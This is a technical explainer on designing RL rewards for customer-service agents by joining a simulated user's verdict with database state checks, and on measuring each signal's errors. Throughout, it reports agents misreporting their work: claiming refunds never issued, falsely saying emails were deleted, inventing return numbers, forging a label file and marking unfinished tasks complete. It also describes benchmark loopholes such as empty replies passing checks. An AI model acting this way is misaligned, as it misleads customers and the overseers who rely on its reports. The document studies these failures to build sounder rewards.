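# Combining simulated-user verdicts with database state checks in agent rewards

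## What the simulated user and the database can each see

A customer-service agent is a language model that talks with customers and can call tools, which are small programs that look up an order, change an address or pay out a refund. Developers often improve such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training shifts the model toward the behaviour that scored well. Practising on real customers would be slow and expensive, so a second language model, called the *simulated user*, plays the customer.

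Practice conversations are hard to score. When one ends, a developer can ask the simulated user whether its problem is solved, or check the service's database for the refund or booking. The two answers can differ because the simulated user's only information about what happened comes from the agent, and the database doesn't record what the agent said. A reward that combines them has to account for both limitations.

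### The training loop

*MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete loop of this kind that makes a good template. Each attempt, or episode, starts with a task, which includes a script for the simulated user (who the customer is, what they want, what they would settle for), a working database in a known starting state, and a policy document for the agent on what the company allows. GPT-4o plays the customer and opens with a request. At each step, the agent either writes a message or calls a tool that reads or changes the database. The episode ends when the user closes the conversation or after 30 turns. A program then gives a reward of 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise, and the training algorithm updates the agent.

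The algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The agent attempts the same task several times, eight in this system, and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes the agent's words and tool calls in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of the eight attempts earn 1 and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages are about +1.73 for the two and −0.58 for the six. The update uses no other evidence about which attempts were good. If one of the two earned its 1 through a scoring mistake, training reinforces it as strongly as the real success. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero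 and the agent learns nothing from the comparison.

This reward can use two signals. The *user verdict*, u, is 1 if the simulated user judges that the agent met its request and 0 otherwise. The *state check*, s, is 1 if a program finds that the final database matches the *target state* and 0 otherwise. The target state is the final database contents that the task's author recorded as correct. The *state difference* is the list of records that changed between the start and the end of the episode. The *joined reward* is the single number that a developer computes from u and s, using a rule covered in a later section.

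The evidence behind the two signals barely overlaps. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of retail and airline customer service that much later work builds on. Its simulated user sees its script and the messages, but not the calls between the agent and the tools. The agent sees only what the tools return from the database. An agent can therefore change the user's verdict, u, just by talking, while the state check, s, changes only when something writes to the database.

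Neither the agent nor the simulated user should know the target state. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of business workflows, makes it a design rule to hide the expected database state and the judge's implementation from both. The need to hide them from the simulated user is easy to overlook, but a simulated user that knew the expected state could reveal it to the agent during the conversation.

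### One refund, four endings

Suppose throughout that a customer paid $40 for an item by credit card and wants a refund. Company policy allows the refund, but only to the original card. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, has a slightly looser retail policy, which allows refunds for returns to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The task author's reference solution contains only one call that changes the database, which refunds $40 for this item to this card. Running that call on the starting database produces the target state, which has one new refund record and no other changes.

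The simulated user's script needs to be written as carefully as the database. Suppose the customer would rather have the $40 on a gift card, and the script doesn't cover what to do if the agent refuses. In one episode the simulated user accepts a refund to the original card. In another it leaves, and the refund never happens. Both responses are reasonable, but only one matches the target state. Yao and colleagues had this problem with payment methods, and rewrote their instructions until they were confident that only one final database was possible. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked every task with a zero or low success rate. The customer's instructions here are therefore to ask for a gift card, and to accept the original card if the agent explains that nothing else is possible.

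| u | s | The conversation | The database at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The agent finds the order, explains that the money can only go back to the card, gets a yes, issues the refund and confirms it. The customer thanks it. | One $40 refund to the original card |
| 1 | 0 | The agent writes that $40 is on its way to the card. It never called the refund tool. The customer thanks it. | No change |
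| 0 | 1 | The agent gets a yes and issues the refund to the card, then writes only that the case is now closed. The customer cannot tell whether any money is coming and says the problem is not solved. | One $40 refund to the original card |
| 0 | 0 | The agent misreads the delivery date and tells the customer that it is too late for a refund. The customer objects and gets nowhere. | No change |

The combination u = 1, s = 0 can also occur when the agent gives in and puts the $40 on a gift card. Nobody misled this customer, who got exactly what it first asked for and may well be happier than the one in the top row. But the refund broke policy, and the database fails the check.

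An unchanged database fails here only because the company owed a refund. If policy had forbidden a refund, the target state would equal the starting state, and an agent that did nothing would pass. The next section measures this weakness.

### Transcript and outcome

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the two kinds of evidence the *transcript* and the *outcome*. The transcript is the complete record of an attempt, including messages, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. The outcome is the final state of the environment. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

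A transcript in this sense contains more than the simulated user sees. In the second row of the table, someone reading the whole transcript would notice that the agent made no refund call, but the simulated user couldn't. Even the recorded tool calls don't reliably show the outcome, because a call can fail and a later call can undo an earlier one. *CARE* (2026), which covers customer-service agents in production, evaluates the goal on the final business state, "not on the agent's account of it".

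The result of a database check also depends on when it runs. When a conversation in *CARE* has to wait for something, such as a review, the simulation moves a virtual clock forward and triggers any events that fall due. If the $40 refund needed a supervisor's approval, a check run right after the agent's last message could fail an episode that a check two simulated days later would pass.

The designer of a state check decides how much of the outcome it covers. Anthropic's illustrative grader for a refund task checks that the ticket is marked as resolved and the refund as processed, and separately that the refund call was for no more than $100. Taken literally, those tests would pass the $40 gift card, because none of them checks where the refund went. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) uses a stricter design. Its programs compare the initial and final databases to verify that every expected change happened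 and no unexpected one did, but they leave the agent free to choose how to do the task. A check like that would catch the gift card, as well as an agent that refunds the right item to the right card but cancels another of the customer's orders along the way.

### What τ-bench-style benchmarks score

In τ-bench the reward is the product of two terms, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the target state produced by the write actions that the task's author annotated. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain certain required information. In one retail task, a customer can either return a water bottle or exchange two other items, prefers whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. To succeed, the agent must make the return its only change to the database, and its messages must include the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The second term is computed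 by a text search, without asking the simulated customer anything.

Barres and colleagues expanded the criteria to five: the database check, assertions about the final state of the world (for example, that a phone has service), natural-language assertions about the conversation, the check on communicated information, and a check that each reference action took place. The user's approval is not one of the criteria. Each task uses some subset of the five, and the telecom tasks use only the assertions about the final state.

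Later papers describe the resulting score in ways that seem slightly inconsistent. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) say a task is solved if the final state is equivalent to the one produced by a reference sequence of tool calls. They write that action and communication checks exist but are left out of the main reward for most tasks. *Divergent Paths* (2026) counts a τ²-bench run as a success when both the final database and the required communications match. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) report database and communication checks for the airline tasks, and for retail a database check that gates an assertion scored by a language model. Probably the subset of criteria varies by task and research groups configure the benchmark differently. Anyone training on these tasks should list the active criteria for each one before calling the result a state check.

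Zhao and colleagues trained on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks but dropped the required-information term because they found that it interfered with learning correct tool use. The remaining reward is close to s alone, so it doesn't penalize the agent in the third row of the table, which refunded the money but didn't tell the customer.

Passing the state check doesn't prove that the agent succeeded. Yao and colleagues concede that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. In their example, an agent issues a return without getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks policy but leaves the database in the same final state as if the customer had confirmed. A fail can also mislead, because the target state reflects the solution the task's author thought of, and a capable agent will sometimes find another. Anthropic describes a τ²-bench flight-booking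 task in which the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and failed the task as written, though its solution was better for the user.

### Ending a conversation and approving of it

In τ-bench, the simulated user ends an episode by writing a stop marker, and the program computes the reward only after that. In τ²-bench, the prompt tells the simulated user to write this marker once the goal in its instructions is satisfied. The marker ends the conversation but does not count as a user verdict, and the score comes from the criteria above.

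The marker would also make a poor verdict. The τ²-bench prompt provides one marker each for a satisfied goal, a transfer to another agent, and a scenario that gives the user too little information to continue, but none for a customer who gives up and leaves unhappy. The customer in the bottom row of the refund table would have to keep arguing until the episode ran out of turns, or use a marker that does not fit.

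Some work does collect the simulated user's opinion. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) adds a survey that human or simulated users fill in after each τ-bench conversation, and keeps it separate from the binary database reward. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes the simulated user's approval one of its two scores. Its agents operate websites on behalf of simulated people. Afterwards, the model that played the person rates its satisfaction from 1 to 5 and judges whether the task was done. If the task changes something on a site, the model answers again after seeing what changed. The benchmark reports these answers alongside task completion without combining them.

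The second round of questions directly tests what a user can see. Among 800 episodes that failed the state check, the simulated users judged 56% done when the agent delivered its result, and 27% once they had seen the state of the site. Some of those approvals were correct, because many of these users had asked the agent to stop at a draft or let them review it first, and a checker written for the finished action failed agents that followed this instruction. Still, the share of approvals fell by about half when the only new information was the state of the site.

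*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) uses the simulated user's approval directly as the reward for training an assistant. The simulated user privately writes an assessment before each of its turns, including a rating from 1 to 5, and GRPO trains the assistant to raise the average rating. On a separate benchmark of user requests, this training raised the share of checklist items that a small assistant satisfied from 28.8% to 41.4%. Using a separate judge model for the reward gave 41.1% and took more than twice the computation. The conversations were general chat with no database behind them, so the experiment cannot show what happens when an agent learns to report refunds it never made.

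*Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single frozen model to play the customer, imitate the tools where no real system exists, and then, in a separate role, judge the result. The judge marks each question on a numbered list of the customer's questions as resolved or not. The reward is the share resolved, or zero if the agent made the same tool call twice in a row. Where an answer depends on customer data, the judge may mark the question resolved only if a successful tool call supports the answer. The customer's persona influences whether it declares the matter resolved in conversation, but that declaration does not count toward the reward. In a second kind of environment, with no simulated customer, the reward is 1 exactly when the agent's actions reproduce the reference end state.

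The simulated user's approval has served as both a benchmark score and a training reward, and state checks have often served as both. None of these systems combines approval and state checks into one number for a customer-service agent.

A developer who wants a user verdict therefore has to ask for it. The simplest way, used by Li and colleagues, is to put the question to the same model, still in its role, after the last message. The developer partly controls what that model has seen by then. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the simulated user has tools for reading and changing a mock phone, and a typical script tells it to consider the problem solved when the status bar shows a signal. A verdict there would rest on something the user had checked. The refund customer has no such tools, so without a view of the database it approves of a $40 refund that is not coming. If it is shown the state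 difference, it can object, but the customer whose $40 went to a gift card would still approve after reading the same kind of list.

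## Measuring how often each signal is wrong

To combine u and s sensibly, a developer needs to know how often each is wrong, and in which direction. A *false accept* occurs when a signal passes an episode that failed, as the user verdict does when the refund customer thanks the agent for $40 that won't arrive. A *false reject* occurs when a signal fails an episode that succeeded, as the state check does when an airline agent finds a better solution than the task's author did.

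The two signals can't grade each other. If they differ, either could be at fault, and if they agree, both could be wrong. Someone therefore has to go through a sample of episodes and decide what really happened. Let y be 1 if that person finds that the episode succeeded, and 0 if it failed. The user verdict then has two error rates:

false accept rate = P(u = 1 | y = 0)

false reject rate = P(u = 0 | y = 1)

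The state check has the same two rates, with s in place of u. They are worth keeping separate because a false accept trains the agent to repeat a failure, while a false reject trains it to avoid something that worked.

### Labelling a sample by hand

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of review to four benchmarks for tool-using agents, including the retail part of τ²-bench. Three experts read the full record of 496 runs: the request, the tool calls and their results, the changes to the environment, and the final reply. They decided whether the agent had done the task, resolved their disagreements, and compared the result with the benchmark's official verdict. The official verdict was wrong in 92 runs, or 18.5%. This figure combines database checks with verdicts from language models, so it doesn't estimate the error rate of either signal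 alone. The review took 89 hours, about 10.8 minutes per run, which gives a fair idea of how much time a developer would need.

The reviewers need a written definition of success before they start. Vaghasiya and colleagues passed a run if the agent achieved the user's objective. Under that definition, the episode in which the customer talked the agent into a $40 gift card was a success, and the state check wrongly failed it. If success also requires following policy, the user verdict was wrong instead. For the refund task, a reasonable definition is that the customer received what policy allows, nothing else in the database changed, and the agent told the customer accurately what it had done. Reviewers should also judge each episode before they see u or s, since either could sway them.

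A purely random sample will contain few examples of the rarer combinations. It is more efficient to sort the episodes into four groups by u and s, label some from each group, and scale the results back up to the size of the group. Here is an invented example for 1,000 training episodes:

| u | s | Episodes | Successes (y = 1) | Failures (y = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 600 | 510 | 90 |
| 1 | 0 | 150 | 30 | 120 |
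| 0 | 1 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 170 | 0 | 170 |

In total, 600 episodes succeeded and 400 failed. The simulated user approved 90 + 120 = 210 of the failures, a false accept rate of 210/400 = 52.5%. The state check passed 90 + 20 = 110 of the 400 failures, a rate of 27.5%. The simulated user rejected 60 of the 600 successes, a false reject rate of 10%, and the state check rejected 30, a rate of 5%.

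A separate measure is the share of the simulated user's approvals that were wrong. The user approved 750 episodes, 210 of which had failed, so this share is 28%. It depends on how often the agent fails, so it will drop as the agent improves, even if the simulated user gets no better at noticing failures. Published studies sometimes report one kind of figure and sometimes the other, and the two are easy to confuse.

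The sample should also cover many tasks. If a task's recorded target state is wrong, s will be wrong in the same way for every attempt at it, so a reviewer learns much less from eight attempts at one task than from single attempts at eight tasks. *SALUS* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, has a simple check that a sample is representative. Its reviewers drew 200 of the 1,534 tasks at random and compared their mix of difficulty levels and databases with that of the full set. The difference wasn't significant, so the error rate they found (68 of the 200 tasks, or 34%) should be a fair estimate for the whole benchmark.

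Developers can also create failures deliberately, which gives them exact labels without reviewing. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk and a script that always handles the case correctly. A program then changed one step of a correct run, for example by skipping the eligibility check or refunding an unauthorised amount, and replayed the calls. This produced 300 faulty runs to compare with 100 correct ones. Mohammadi asked a mid-sized language model to flag the faulty runs, giving it only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, which is roughly the evidence a simulated user has.

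Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged. The model flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because the text it saw was identical. These rates therefore don't show that it detected the faults. Overall, it flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs. A developer who counts only the failures that a simulated user rejects could mistake a tendency to reject runs for an ability to detect faults, so false rejects need to be measured too.

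Manufactured faults are better for comparing two versions of a verdict than for estimating error rates in training, because the designer decides how common each fault is and a real agent will fail in different proportions. Small samples also leave the error rates uncertain. When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step of the run, it flagged none of the 100 correct runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If it were that high and only 5% of real episodes were faulty, barely more than half of the model's flags would be right.

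### Where state checks go wrong

An agent that returns only empty responses passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks are impossible by design. For example, the customer may ask to change a ticket that policy does not allow anyone to change. The agent is supposed to look up the rules and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, just as doing nothing would.

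This agent sends only empty messages, so no customer gets an answer and every episode is a failure. Its pass rate is therefore the state check's false accept rate, which is 38% for the airline tasks and 6% for retail, where fewer tasks are impossible. A working agent fails in other ways, so its rate would be different. An error rate for the state check doesn't mean much unless the tasks and the agent are also given. The user verdict should be more useful here, since a customer who gets no answer has little reason to approve.

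Zhu and colleagues propose three tests for any check that compares the final state with a target. The first is whether the target includes every state that a successful agent could reach. Under the looser retail policy of τ²-bench, a refund could go to the original card or to an existing gift card. If the target state contained only the card refund, the check would falsely reject an agent that correctly used the gift card.

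The next test is whether the check also covers records unrelated to the task, as the programs in AppWorld-UL do. Comparing the whole database prevents false accepts such as the refund with an extra cancelled order, but it can create new false rejects if harmless differences, such as the wording of a free-text note, make the comparison fail. Vaghasiya and colleagues list over-specified states among the causes of wrong verdicts. A sensible compromise is to compare everything by default and name the few fields allowed to vary.

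The remaining test is whether the target is complex enough that an agent couldn't reach it by making trivial changes. The refund task passes because the agent has to get the item, the amount and the card right. A task that calls for a refusal fails because the correct final database is identical to the starting one. Improving the comparison won't fix that, because the evidence that the agent handled the request properly is in the conversation.

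Checks on the agent's messages also have loopholes. Zhu and colleagues found that in 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, τ-bench searches the agent's messages for text copied word for word from the database. An agent that prints the entire database passes these checks.

Even a well-designed comparison can give wrong results if its target states are wrong. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which extends τ-bench's format to upset customers and new domains, replayed every task's reference solution to make sure that it ran, then reviewed all 580 tasks by hand and corrected 101. Replaying a solution shows that the calls work, but not that they are what the customer's instructions and the policy require. Other task sets seem to be cleaner. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) ran an automated audit of the 114 telecom tasks in τ²-bench and found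 no major faults and only five tasks with minor ones, though such an audit may miss things that a person would catch.

The most striking evidence against the state check comes from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, in which 451 people played the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks, with three conversations per task and an agent built on GPT-5.2. Afterwards they said whether the agent had succeeded. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that earned a reward of 0 to be successful, compared with 67% of those that earned a reward of 1. They judged the other 33% of the conversations with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance were also nearly the same in the two groups.

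These percentages are calculated separately for conversations that earned the reward and those that didn't, so they need converting before they can be compared with the error rates defined above. With human customers, the agent earned the reward in 63.6% of 495 conversations, or about 315. If we take the customers' answers as y, the reward rejected about 127 of 338 successes (38%) and accepted about 104 of 157 failures (66%).

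Both rates are probably too high. The participants were playing a role and weren't responsible for enforcing the company's policy, so a customer who got the forbidden gift card could reasonably report a success. Participants could also answer that the agent had not completed the task because of a policy issue, which it clearly explained. That answer describes a correct refusal, and 81% of the conversations that received it earned the reward. If the 33% includes these, as seems likely, many of the supposed false accepts were not errors. The participants' answers are better evidence of what customers think than of what the agent should have done. The experts in Vaghasiya and colleagues' review, who read the whole record, disagreed with the official verdict much less often, though on a different mix of tasks.

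### Where user verdicts go wrong

Few researchers ask a simulated customer for a verdict, so the evidence about u is less direct. In the same human study, GPT-5.1 filled in the survey for the conversations that people had rated. It rated the experience much more generously than they did, by an average of 1.11 points for human-likeness (on a scale with three steps) and 0.83 points for willingness to use the agent again. But it rated task completion slightly more strictly, by 0.15 points. The other models generally showed the same pattern.

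This suggests that asking "Did the agent do what you asked?" should produce fewer false accepts than "Are you satisfied?", because the models inflate satisfaction most. Getting a simulator to behave more like a person is harder than rewording the question. When prompted to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, GPT-5-mini became less polite, as intended, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the study's 100-point index.

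Better wording can't help when the agent gives the customer false information. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and music apps. They added pressure to each task, such as a query limit or an order from someone in authority, and compared the agent's reports with the record of its actions. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its queries while cleaning up a Gmail inbox. It deleted nothing but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In another, login and API errors kept GLM 5.3 FlashX from returning any of the items in an Amazon order, but it claimed success and made up return numbers.

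A customer who sees only the messages cannot detect either of these, and the invented return numbers would probably make the second report more convincing. The rate of misleading reports varied widely between models: 24.8% of judged runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 15.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and none for Claude Opus 5. A language model judged the runs. The experiment used pressure to provoke misleading reports, so ordinary customer service should produce fewer of them. The experiment also had no simulated customer whose approvals could be counted. Still, the spread between models shows that the false accept rate of u depends heavily on the agent. Since training changes the agent and rewards it for convincing the customer, a rate that a developer measures before training may be far too low by the end.

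Some misleading statements are harder to classify. In a refund case from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5.5 calls its refund tool, which twice returns that the order is not eligible. The agent truthfully tells the customer that it can't process the refund. It then advises the customer to request a manual review, and says that once the review corrects the order's status, the refund should go to the original card. The paper counts this assurance as deception because nothing in the record supports it, though many customers would leave the conversation satisfied.

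In 50 of the faulty runs in Mohammadi's experiment, the program added a false promise of this sort to an otherwise correct reply. The model that read only the request and the reply flagged half of these runs, but it also flagged 34% of the same replies without the promise, so the promise made little difference. In another 50 runs, the agent stopped early and sent only a holding message. The model flagged all of these, against 34% of the matching correct runs. A simulated customer can probably be trusted to notice when the agent hasn't answered, but not when it has answered falsely.

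The simulated user can also invent evidence, even in the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, where it could check the mock phone. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) describes a simulated user, built on the small model Gemma-26B, that said its picture message had gone through when no tool had reported this and the last relevant check had failed. In another episode, it said it was turning off airplane mode but never made the tool call. If a simulated user has tools, the program that records u should confirm that the user used them before giving its verdict.

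Finally, a model may answer the same question differently each time. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench, a benchmark scored by a language model, 23 times with the same setup, and the agent's score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. A developer can easily measure this part of the error by asking the simulated user the same question several times after the same finished conversation and counting how often u changes.

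### Errors that the two signals share

Two signals catch fewer failures together if they tend to make the same mistakes. In the invented table, the user verdict accepts 52.5% of failures and the state check accepts 27.5%. If the errors were independent, 0.525 × 0.275, or 14.4%, of failures would pass both. In the table, 90 of the 400 failures pass both, or 22.5%, so a reward that required both signals to pass would let through about 56% more failures than independence would predict. There are several reasons to expect the same pattern in practice.

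The simulated user affects both signals. It supplies the verdict u, and what it tells the agent, and when, affects which calls the agent makes. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran τ-bench's retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. This score doesn't include the user's approval, so the whole difference came from how the simulated customers behaved. Jain and Sandhu found a wider range, from 64.4% to 79.6%, across seven simulated users with GPT-5.5 as the agent.

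Agents succeeded less often overall with human customers than with simulated ones. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks, spread evenly over six levels of difficulty, on which the agent's success rate with a simulated customer averaged 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%. On the hardest tasks, which the agent had never completed in five attempts with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Regression to the mean probably explains part of both differences, because five attempts give only a rough measure of a task's difficulty. The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* used a stronger agent and all 165 tasks,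 and reports success rates of 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

Simulated users can make a task easier by revealing too much. Suppose the refund customer should insist on a gift card until the agent explains the policy, but instead opens with "I'd like a gift card, but back to my card is fine too." The agent refunds the card, the customer is happy, and u and s are both 1. An agent that would have given in to a firmer customer gets the same reward as one that would have followed the policy.

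A reviewer looking only at the outcome would call this a success, and by the definition above it is one, but the agent succeeded at an easier task than the one in the script. The review form therefore needs a second question about whether the simulated user followed its instructions. If it didn't, the episode provides little information about the agent, whatever y is.

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, call an episode an *illusory success* if the final state is correct but the simulated user broke its rules on the way there. With five existing designs for simulated users, 48.1% to 60.6% of successes were illusory. With their own design, which keeps a list of the customer's unfinished goals and updates it after every message, the share was 33.6%. When they read the conversations, they found that many simulated users had revealed key information too early or compromised as soon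 as the agent struggled.

One example is a hotel booking. The simulated customer is supposed to ask for expensive hotels, and to choose the cheapest of these only if there are several. The agent finds two hotels, and the customer immediately picks the cheaper one. This happens to be the right hotel, so the final state passes the check, but the agent never had to deal with the customer's real preference.

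These high rates come from a strict standard. A language model scores each episode and counts it as illusory if the simulated user breaks any one of twelve criteria, some of which concern format. In the hotel example, it isn't obvious that the agent would have done anything wrong with a better-behaved customer. Jain and Sandhu, who used task-specific criteria and mostly stronger models, found violations in 24.4% of successful episodes.

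They also measured whether violations go along with a higher score, which Zheng and colleagues did not. The most common violation, with 480 cases, was volunteering information before the agent asked for it. When it occurred, the agent's pass rate was 4.3 points lower on average, but the median effect was a rise of 3.3 points, and the direction varied between models and domains. So the evidence doesn't show that volunteering information reliably raises s. GPT-5.5 may be good enough to ask for what it needs. A weaker agent, such as one early in training, could benefit more, but that is a guess.

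In successful episodes where the simulated customer volunteered information, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls on average and asked fewer questions. Training on these episodes would reinforce an agent for skipping work that a real customer would require.

Customers who concede too easily had a different effect. Jain and Sandhu group conceding with other ways of abandoning the script, such as ending the conversation early. The 134 violations in this group lowered the agent's pass rate by 51.5 points on average, which makes sense because the target state usually assumes that the customer holds out for what the script says. If the refund customer gives up at the first obstacle and says it is satisfied, the result is u = 1 and s = 0, so the disagreement is at least visible. Conceding should raise both signals mainly when the concession leads to the target state, as in the impossible airline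 tasks. If the customer is meant to argue for a forbidden change but accepts the first refusal, an agent that would have made the change under pressure passes anyway.

Choosing a simulated user by how often the agent succeeds with it makes the problem worse. Zheng and colleagues trained small models to play the customer, using either all the successful conversations or only the individual messages that followed the rules. For the two existing designs they tried on retail tasks, training on successful conversations gave the agent a higher success rate but produced simulated users that followed their instructions less faithfully. Conversations in which the customer leaks information succeed more often, so they make up more of the training data.

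The agent can also make both signals fail at once by producing false evidence in data that the state check reads. Zhang and colleagues describe a task that required forwarding a cabinet's return label to the user's friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent reported this honestly. Another wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent received the higher task-completion score, and the user would also have been pleased with it until the friend tried to use the label.

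Database fields that the agent fills in about its own work carry the same risk. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the requested songs to a playlist, skipped the requested removals, and marked the to-do item as complete. A state check that relied on that mark would only reread the agent's claim. For a refund, a ticket status of "resolved" is weak evidence if the agent can set it, but a payment record that only the refund tool can create is much stronger.

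Both signals can miss the same failure. Mohammadi's refund desk allows an agent to refund an order without checking that it is eligible, as many real payment systems would. If the order turns out to be eligible, the customer gets the right amount and the right message, and the database is correct. In 125 of the 300 faulty runs, both the final outcome and the reply were the same as in a correct run. A state check would pass all 125, and a customer would have no reason to complain. The share depends on how Mohammadi chose the faults, but it shows how many failures both signals can miss when the rules concern the order of the steps. Both signals would also miss the misleading assurance from the GPT-5.5 refund agent. The company owed no refund, so an unchanged database was correct, and the assurance appeared only in the conversation with a customer who couldn't check it.

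All of these failures are in the top row of the table, where both signals are 1 and nobody has an obvious reason to look, so that row needs the most labels. If reviewers label 100 of its 600 episodes and find 15 failures, the whole row could plausibly contain about 50 to 130. The share of all failures that both signals accept would then be between 13% and 30%, too wide a range to tell whether the signals' errors are independent. Labelling 400 of the episodes would narrow the range to roughly 18% to 26% and would take 72 hours at 10.8 minutes per episode.

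## Choosing a rule that joins the two signals

Once a developer knows how often u and s are wrong, the next step is to choose a rule that combines them into one reward. Any sensible rule assigns 1 when both signals pass and 0 when both fail. The rules differ in the reward they assign to the two disagreements in the refund table. In one, the agent promised $40 and never sent it (u = 1, s = 0). In the other, the agent sent the $40 but told the customer only that the case was closed (u = 0, s = 1).

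### What each rule pays

| Rule | Formula | u = 1, s = 1 | u = 1, s = 0 | u = 0, s = 1 | u = 0, s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must pass | us | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either may pass | u + s − us | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | wu + (1 − w)s | 1 | w | 1 − w | 0 |
| Gate | s(0.7 + 0.3u) | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

If the user verdict and the state check must both pass, a refund the agent doesn't explain gets the same reward as no refund. If either is enough, promising a refund but never issuing it gets the same reward as a proper refund. A weighted sum gives partial credit for each signal, with a weight w between 0 and 1 on the user verdict and 1 − w on the state check. A gate gives 0 unless the state check passes, in which case it gives 0.7, plus 0.3 if the user approves. With w = 0.3, the sum and the gate differ only for the empty promise, where the sum gives 0.3 and the gate gives 0.

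Anthropic describes three ways to combine graders: binary scoring, in which all must pass; weighted scoring, in which their combined score must reach a threshold; and a hybrid. "Both must pass" is binary scoring, and the gate is a hybrid, because the state check is compulsory and the user verdict only adds credit. Weighted scoring differs from the weighted sum in the table because it applies a threshold. With w = 0.3, the combined score can only be 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1, so a threshold of 0.8 gives "both must pass", 0.5 gives the state check alone, and 0.2 gives "either may pass". To keep the partial credit, a developer has to use the sum itself as the reward.

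Published training systems use both products and sums. *SpeechGym* (2026), which trains voice agents on τ²-bench tasks, multiplies the benchmark's yes-or-no criteria for each task, so one failure brings the reward to 0. *RL-ADA* (2026) trains business dialogue agents on a sum that includes a judge's score between −2 and +2, with deductions of 1.2 for skipping an identity check and 1.8 for not calling a required tool. If the deductions are simply added to the judge's score, a top score outweighs either one. Sums carry this risk in general, because a good result on one term can make up for a failure that should have been decisive. The weights in *RL-ADA* came from early observations of training stability, and nobody has yet tested how much they matter.

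### How joining changes the error rates

Let a be a signal's true accept rate (the share of successes it passes, or 1 minus its false reject rate) and f its false accept rate. Suppose the two signals' errors are independent, meaning that among failures, knowing u tells you nothing about s, and likewise among successes. Then the probabilities multiply:

both must pass: true accept rate = a_u × a_s, false accept rate = f_u × f_s

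either may pass: true accept rate = 1 − (1 − a_u)(1 − a_s), false accept rate = 1 − (1 − f_u)(1 − f_s)

Requiring both lowers both rates, so it lets through fewer failures but rejects more successes. Accepting either does the opposite.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 hypothetical episodes succeeded. The user verdict accepts 95% of successes and 40% of failures, and the state check accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures. If the two signals err independently, a rule that requires both to pass accepts 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of successes and 0.40 × 0.05 = 2% of failures. That is 427.5 successes and 10 failures on average, so the rule's *precision*, the share of accepted episodes that are real successes, is 97.7%.

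The table compares the rules on two measures. The first is the share of all reward that goes to successes, which equals precision when a rule's reward is always 0 or 1. The second is the average reward of a success minus that of a failure, which for such a rule equals the true accept rate minus the false accept rate. The last two columns recalculate both measures with u accepting 90% of failures, as it might after the agent has learned to say whatever pleases the simulated user.

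| Rule | Share to successes | Gap | Share, u exploited | Gap, u exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User verdict alone | 70.4% | 0.55 | 51.4% | 0.05 |
| State check alone | 94.7% | 0.85 | 94.7% | 0.85 |
| Both must pass | 97.7% | 0.835 | 95.0% | 0.81 |
| Either may pass | 69.8% | 0.565 | 52.4% | 0.09 |
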